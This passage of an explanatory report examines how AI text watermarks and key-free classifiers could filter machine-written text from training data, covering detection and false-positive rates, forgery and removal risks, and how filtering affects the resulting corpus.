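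With this version, changing one word in a sentence changes all the sentence's digits, so the researchers also tried hashing every run of three, four or five words separately. A sentence of 20 words contains 51 such runs, and changing a word in the middle affects only 12 of them. This lowered the detection rate, to 77 per cent for French at the same loss of quality. Hashing single words didn't work, because a few very common words biased the count in many unmarked documents.

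A filter with these rates would have been useful to a company that produced most of the machine translations itself. If one watermarked system had produced the 44.5 per cent of the Hindi material that was machine-translated, a filter that caught 90 per cent of it and wrongly removed 5.6 per cent of the rest would have cut the machine-translated share to about 8 per cent. But the plug-ins may have come from several companies, and Google's hash function could have detected only Google's translations.

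### Who can run a detector

AI companies can still recognise only their own watermarks. Google can remove Gemini's text from a crawl and Anthropic can remove Claude's, but neither can recognise the other's. But each company most needs to find its own text, because a new model trained on it could learn the watermark's tilts toward certain words, which the same key would then reinforce. Filtering also removes a larger share of the watermark pattern than of the watermarked documents, because the documents a detector misses tend to have the weakest watermarks.

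Other developers need a company's permission to use its detector. Anthropic offers its text detector as a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU, and to some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. These groups don't include rival developers that want to clean crawled training data.

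OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announces a public checker for images and audio, designed to find only OpenAI's own signals. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, had to rebuild the textGrain detector from OpenAI's technical report because the company hasn't released the detector. Google has published the code of SynthID-Text, but using it to find Gemini's text requires Google's key.

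The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) allows such restrictions for plain text, because detection is less reliable there than for images. Companies that sign it must still give verified experts free access to their detectors, with no limit on the number of requests. These experts include researchers and universities, so a university could in principle check a public archive such as Common Crawl and publish the labels for everyone. But experts must have a "legitimate need", and it isn't clear whether preparing training data would qualify. Checking would also be slow, since a billion pages at 100 requests per second would take 116 days for each company's detector.

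Some AI-generated text will have no watermark to find. The EU code exempts text under 200 tokens, and the Commission's guidelines place source code outside the marking duty, according to law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026).

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that someone with a document of unknown origin doesn't have to try every company's detector in turn. They can choose among several solutions:

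- a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the text that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of companies
- another arrangement that works comparably well.

The signpost would help data curation most, because a public sign that a text needs Anthropic's detector already labels the text. With the other solutions, companies could still decide who gets a detection result. The code also requires any replacement detector to recognise text marked for the old one, which is useful for crawls that contain years of older pages.

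Ten independent detectors that each wrongly flag 1 per cent of human documents would together flag 9.6 per cent. A signpost would avoid most of these errors by limiting each document to one detector.

### Making half of the key public

Companies keep their detectors private mainly because a public one could help people remove or forge watermarks. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, building on TextSeal, Meta's two-key watermark.

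In their design, the software uses both keys equally often, and the company publishes only one. Anyone can test a text with the public key, while the company tests it with both.

The private key also helps to expose tampering. For each token, the company subtracts the private score from the public one. In untouched text, neither score tends to be higher, so the differences should roughly cancel out. Someone who uses the public detector to forge a watermark raises the public scores but not the private ones. To test whether an imbalance could be due to chance, the company randomly flips the signs of the differences many times, adding them up each time. If the real total is higher than all of 999 random totals, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

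How much a public detector helps a forger depends on what it reveals. With scores for every token and no private key, forgeries succeeded on up to 79 per cent of texts, compared with about 1 per cent at most when the detector gave only a yes or no. When Milis and colleagues published scores for only half of the watermark, the best forgeries passed the public detector almost every time, but the company's own tests caught most of them. Forgers who adapted to those tests got up to 45 per cent of their texts past the company.

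Removing a watermark hardly requires a detector. Rewriting a text with another model, without any feedback from a detector, defeated the full detector in 70 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the watermark.

The public half has two weaknesses for someone cleaning training data. It carries less of the signal, so after random edits to 20 per cent of the text, the public detector missed 62.5 per cent of passages, while the detector with both keys missed 26.9 per cent. A curator with only the public key also can't run the tampering test, so forgeries that the company would catch still look genuine. *DHMark* (2026), a proposal for a public-key watermark, likewise says that public detection lets anyone check a text but proves little about its origin unless the ability to create a valid watermark is controlled.

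### A filter applied to 1,000 documents

To see what a watermark filter could achieve, suppose that models wrote 300 of 1,000 new web documents, and that 150 of those 300 have a watermark the curator can test for. The detector catches 80 per cent of the marked documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the unmarked ones.

| | Human-written | Machine-written, marked | Machine-written, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
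| Before filtering | 700 | 150 | 150 |
| Removed | 7 | 120 | 1.5 |
| Kept | 693 | 30 | 148.5 |

The filter keeps 871.5 documents, of which models wrote 178.5. It lowers the machine-written share from 30 per cent to 20.5 per cent, but also removes about 7 human-written documents.

A better detector wouldn't help much. Even one that made no mistakes would leave all 150 unmarked documents, or 17.6 per cent of the remainder. The result depends far more on how much of the machine-written text has a watermark in the first place:

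| Share of machine text that is marked | Machine-written share after this filter | After a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 10.8% | 4.1% |

The detection rate of 80 per cent is close to OpenAI's own figure for 200-token passages, but it may be too high for other watermarks. In tests of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Nemecek and colleagues detected only 39 per cent of 200-token passages and 56 to 59 per cent of 400-token ones, also with 1 per cent false positives. At a detection rate of 39 per cent, the filter in the example would leave a machine-written share of 25.7 per cent.

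### When the error rate is wrong

The example also assumes that the detector actually flags only 1 per cent of unmarked documents. Dao and colleagues tested this assumption on several watermarks, with 1,000 keys for each. They generally used 10,000 passages of up to 1,000 tokens from each of several text collections.

Some watermark keys wrongly flag too much unwatermarked text because they happen to favour common phrases. For green lists and Gumbel-max with a one-token window, roughly one key in ten had a false-positive rate above 1.5 per cent on ordinary web text, although the average over keys was below 1 per cent. SynthID-Text and the rebuilt textGrain use four-token windows, which largely avoided the problem except in repetitive text such as code.

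SynthID-Text has a second weakness. It can use either a simple average of its scores or a trained detector that learns how to weigh them. No formula gives the false-positive rate of the trained version, so its users have to set the threshold by testing it on a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues set it on web pages at 1 per cent, then tested other kinds of text:

| Unmarked text | Wrongly flagged by the trained detector |
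|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.4% |
| Other web pages from the same collection | 1.1% |
| Scientific papers | 2.0% |
| Emails | 10.7% |
| European Parliament debates | 20.4% |
| Court opinions | 20.8% |
| Python code | 34.1% |

The simple average stayed at about 1 per cent on all of them. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses a version of the trained detector but can't confirm it, and they don't know how any company sets its threshold. A company that tested its detector separately on code and legal text could avoid most of these errors.

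Errors like these would change the make-up of a corpus. Of 1,000 human-written documents (800 web pages, 100 court opinions and 100 Python files), the trained detector would remove about 9 web pages, 21 opinions and 34 Python files. That is 64 documents instead of the expected 10, and more than half are code. A model trained on the rest would be trained on noticeably less code and legal text, for reasons unrelated to who wrote it.

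Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold for watermarks whose false-positive rate is correct on average over keys. To keep false positives at 1 per cent, they set the detector to a rate of 0.0025 per cent. If more than one key in 200 had a false-positive rate above 0.5 per cent, the average over all keys would exceed 0.5 per cent of 0.5 per cent, which is 0.0025 per cent. So at least 199 keys in 200 must have a rate of 0.5 per cent or less, whatever the kind of text. On 1,000-token passages, the stricter threshold reduced detection from 97.8 to 93.4 per cent for the simple SynthID-Text detector and made no measurable difference for textGrain. Detection falls more on short passages. The method doesn't work for the trained detector, because its average error rate isn't known for new kinds of text.

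Someone cleaning a corpus, unlike a teacher judging one essay, can test the detector on text published before a company introduced its watermark. That text can't contain the watermark, so any older court opinions or code the detector flags are false positives. This check needs regular updating. When Dao and colleagues set the trained detector's threshold on one year's web text and tested it on later years, its errors increased as the gap grew.

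### Filters that need no key

Commercial classifiers such as Pangram and GPTZero learn to tell human from machine writing by training on examples of both. They don't need a company's cooperation and can recognise text from models that have no watermark. In the example with 1,000 documents, suppose that a classifier catches 80 per cent of all machine-written text and wrongly flags 4.2 per cent of human text, the error rate that the marketing firm Graphite measured for its detector. Assuming that the two detectors make independent errors, the results compare as follows:

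| Filter | Machine-written share afterwards | Human documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark detector | 20.5% | 7 |
| Classifier | 8.2% | 29 |
| Both, removing anything that either flags | 5.1% | 36 |

The classifier does much better because it isn't limited to watermarked text. But its error rates aren't guaranteed to hold for new kinds of writing. Dao and colleagues point out that GPTZero produces the most false positives on short documents, and that earlier classifiers flagged essays by non-native English writers far more often than those by native writers. In 2023, OpenAI took down a classifier it had built, which was too often wrong. The EU code treats detection without a watermark key as optional because the technology wasn't mature enough to meet the law's requirements when the code was published.

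*SynthSentry*, a method that Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, proposed for cleaning training data, scores whole batches of documents instead of judging them one by one. It measures three things: how varied the vocabulary is, how many rare word sequences occur, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then calculates how far the batch lies from a sample of text written before generative AI became common:

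s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

f contains the three measurements, μ contains their averages in the older sample, and Σ describes how they vary together in that sample. Dividing by Σ keeps the method from counting the same evidence twice when two measurements usually rise and fall together.

The evidence for the method is still limited. In the main test, which used artificially repetitive text, vocabulary alone ranked batches by their share of synthetic text better than the combined score did (a correlation of 0.97 against 0.93). The false-positive rate also depended on how the researchers set the threshold. When they aimed for a rate of 5 per cent, a simple way of setting the threshold wrongly flagged 21 per cent of human-style legal, medical and encyclopedic text. Using a separate, larger sample to set it lowered the rate to between 4 and 7 per cent for every kind of text tested.

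Computing time is another obstacle. On one processor core, the three language models needed between 3,674 and 7,047 hours per billion tokens. At those rates, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take 37 to 70 million hours. Myakala and colleagues describe this as an upper limit, because graphics processors and batching would speed up the work considerably, but they haven't measured by how much.

Their pruning test shows that an aggressive filter can remove facts a model would otherwise learn. They mixed eight invented facts into a small corpus that was 70 per cent synthetic, removed the most suspicious batches and fine-tuned a model on the rest. The model learned the facts about equally well until they removed 75 per cent of the corpus. By then the filter had started to delete the facts themselves, and the share the model could recall fell from 100 to 75 per cent in one version and from 88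 to 63 per cent in the other. Removing synthetic text never improved the results, but the test left no room for improvement because the facts were so easy to memorise.

The simplest filter is a cut-off date. Using only text from before 2022 avoids nearly all chatbot writing without a detector, but it would also remove all 700 human documents from the new crawl in the example, along with everything people have written about later events. Older text isn't purely human either, as the Tagalog and Hindi figures from 2011 show. A cut-off date is more useful for collecting reference samples to test other filters than for filtering an entire corpus.

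### How watermarks could help

A watermark detector takes little compute because it needs no language model, whereas *SynthSentry* has to run three. But only someone with the key has this advantage. A developer without it would have to send billions of pages to another company's detector, which would be slow, could be expensive, and would reveal to a competitor what the developer is collecting.

Known error rates are useful even when a detector can't be trusted on a single document. If it flags a share f of a website's pages, catches a share t of marked pages and wrongly flags a share w of the others, the marked share of the site is about

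(f − w) / (t − w)

In the example, the detector flags 12.85 per cent of the documents, which gives (0.1285 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.15, the correct share. A curator could use such estimates to compare thousands of websites. But the formula gives the wrong share if w is wrong. The trained SynthID-Text detector flags 10.7 per cent of a collection of human emails, so the formula would give a marked share of 12 per cent when the true share is zero. Testing the detector on older emails first would reveal the error.

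Curators can also give flagged documents less weight in training instead of deleting them. Halving their weight would lower the machine-written share in the example to 25.6 per cent and lose the equivalent of 3.5 human-written documents instead of 7. Since good synthetic text can improve a model, curators could also put flagged documents through stricter quality checks and keep the best.

Quality checks can find good documents without any watermark, but they can't detect that thousands of well-written documents share the tilts of one watermark key. A developer with the key can limit how much of the corpus follows the same pattern. Checking for the watermark is also the most reliable way for a company to catch its own earlier output before its next model trains on it, which was Google's original purpose.

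### How watermarks could do harm

A watermark shows that a model chose the words, but the ideas may still be a person's. If Claude had translated 100 of the 700 human documents in the example, the filter would remove about 80 of those and 6 of the rest, instead of 7 in total. Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody has measured how often this happens with deployed detectors. People who write in a second language rely more on such help, so the filter would probably remove their writing most often.

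The problem mainly concerns translations and thorough rewrites. Removing them makes sense if the developer wants to avoid a model's wording, since a translation by Claude is in Claude's wording. But if the aim is to keep human knowledge and experience, deleting them is a mistake, and giving them a lower weight would be better.

Unmarked machine text causes the opposite problem, because it can pass as human. In the example, a curator who labelled the documents left after filtering "human-written" would be wrong about one in five of them. Publishers of low-quality articles could also switch to an open-weight model or rewrite their text to remove the watermark, while people who don't think about watermarks continue to post marked text. The filter would then remove the less harmful machine text.

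The filter doesn't add any unmarked text, though, and the remaining corpus still has a smaller machine-written share than before. The harm comes from taking "no watermark found" to mean "human-written" and relaxing other checks. The origin of those documents is unknown, so they still need a classifier and the usual quality tests.

Forged watermarks are a less likely but more deliberate threat. Someone could add a watermark to another person's writing so that AI developers, or search engines with similar filters, exclude it. Keeping detectors private makes this difficult. A public detector that gave detailed scores would make forgery easier, but Milis and colleagues' results suggest that one giving only yes-or-no answers would hardly help.

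A forger also has to change the wording, so the watermark is in an altered copy and the original has no watermark. The original is at risk mainly when a developer removes near-duplicates and keeps the forged copy, which the watermark filter then deletes. Running the filter before removing duplicates would prevent this.
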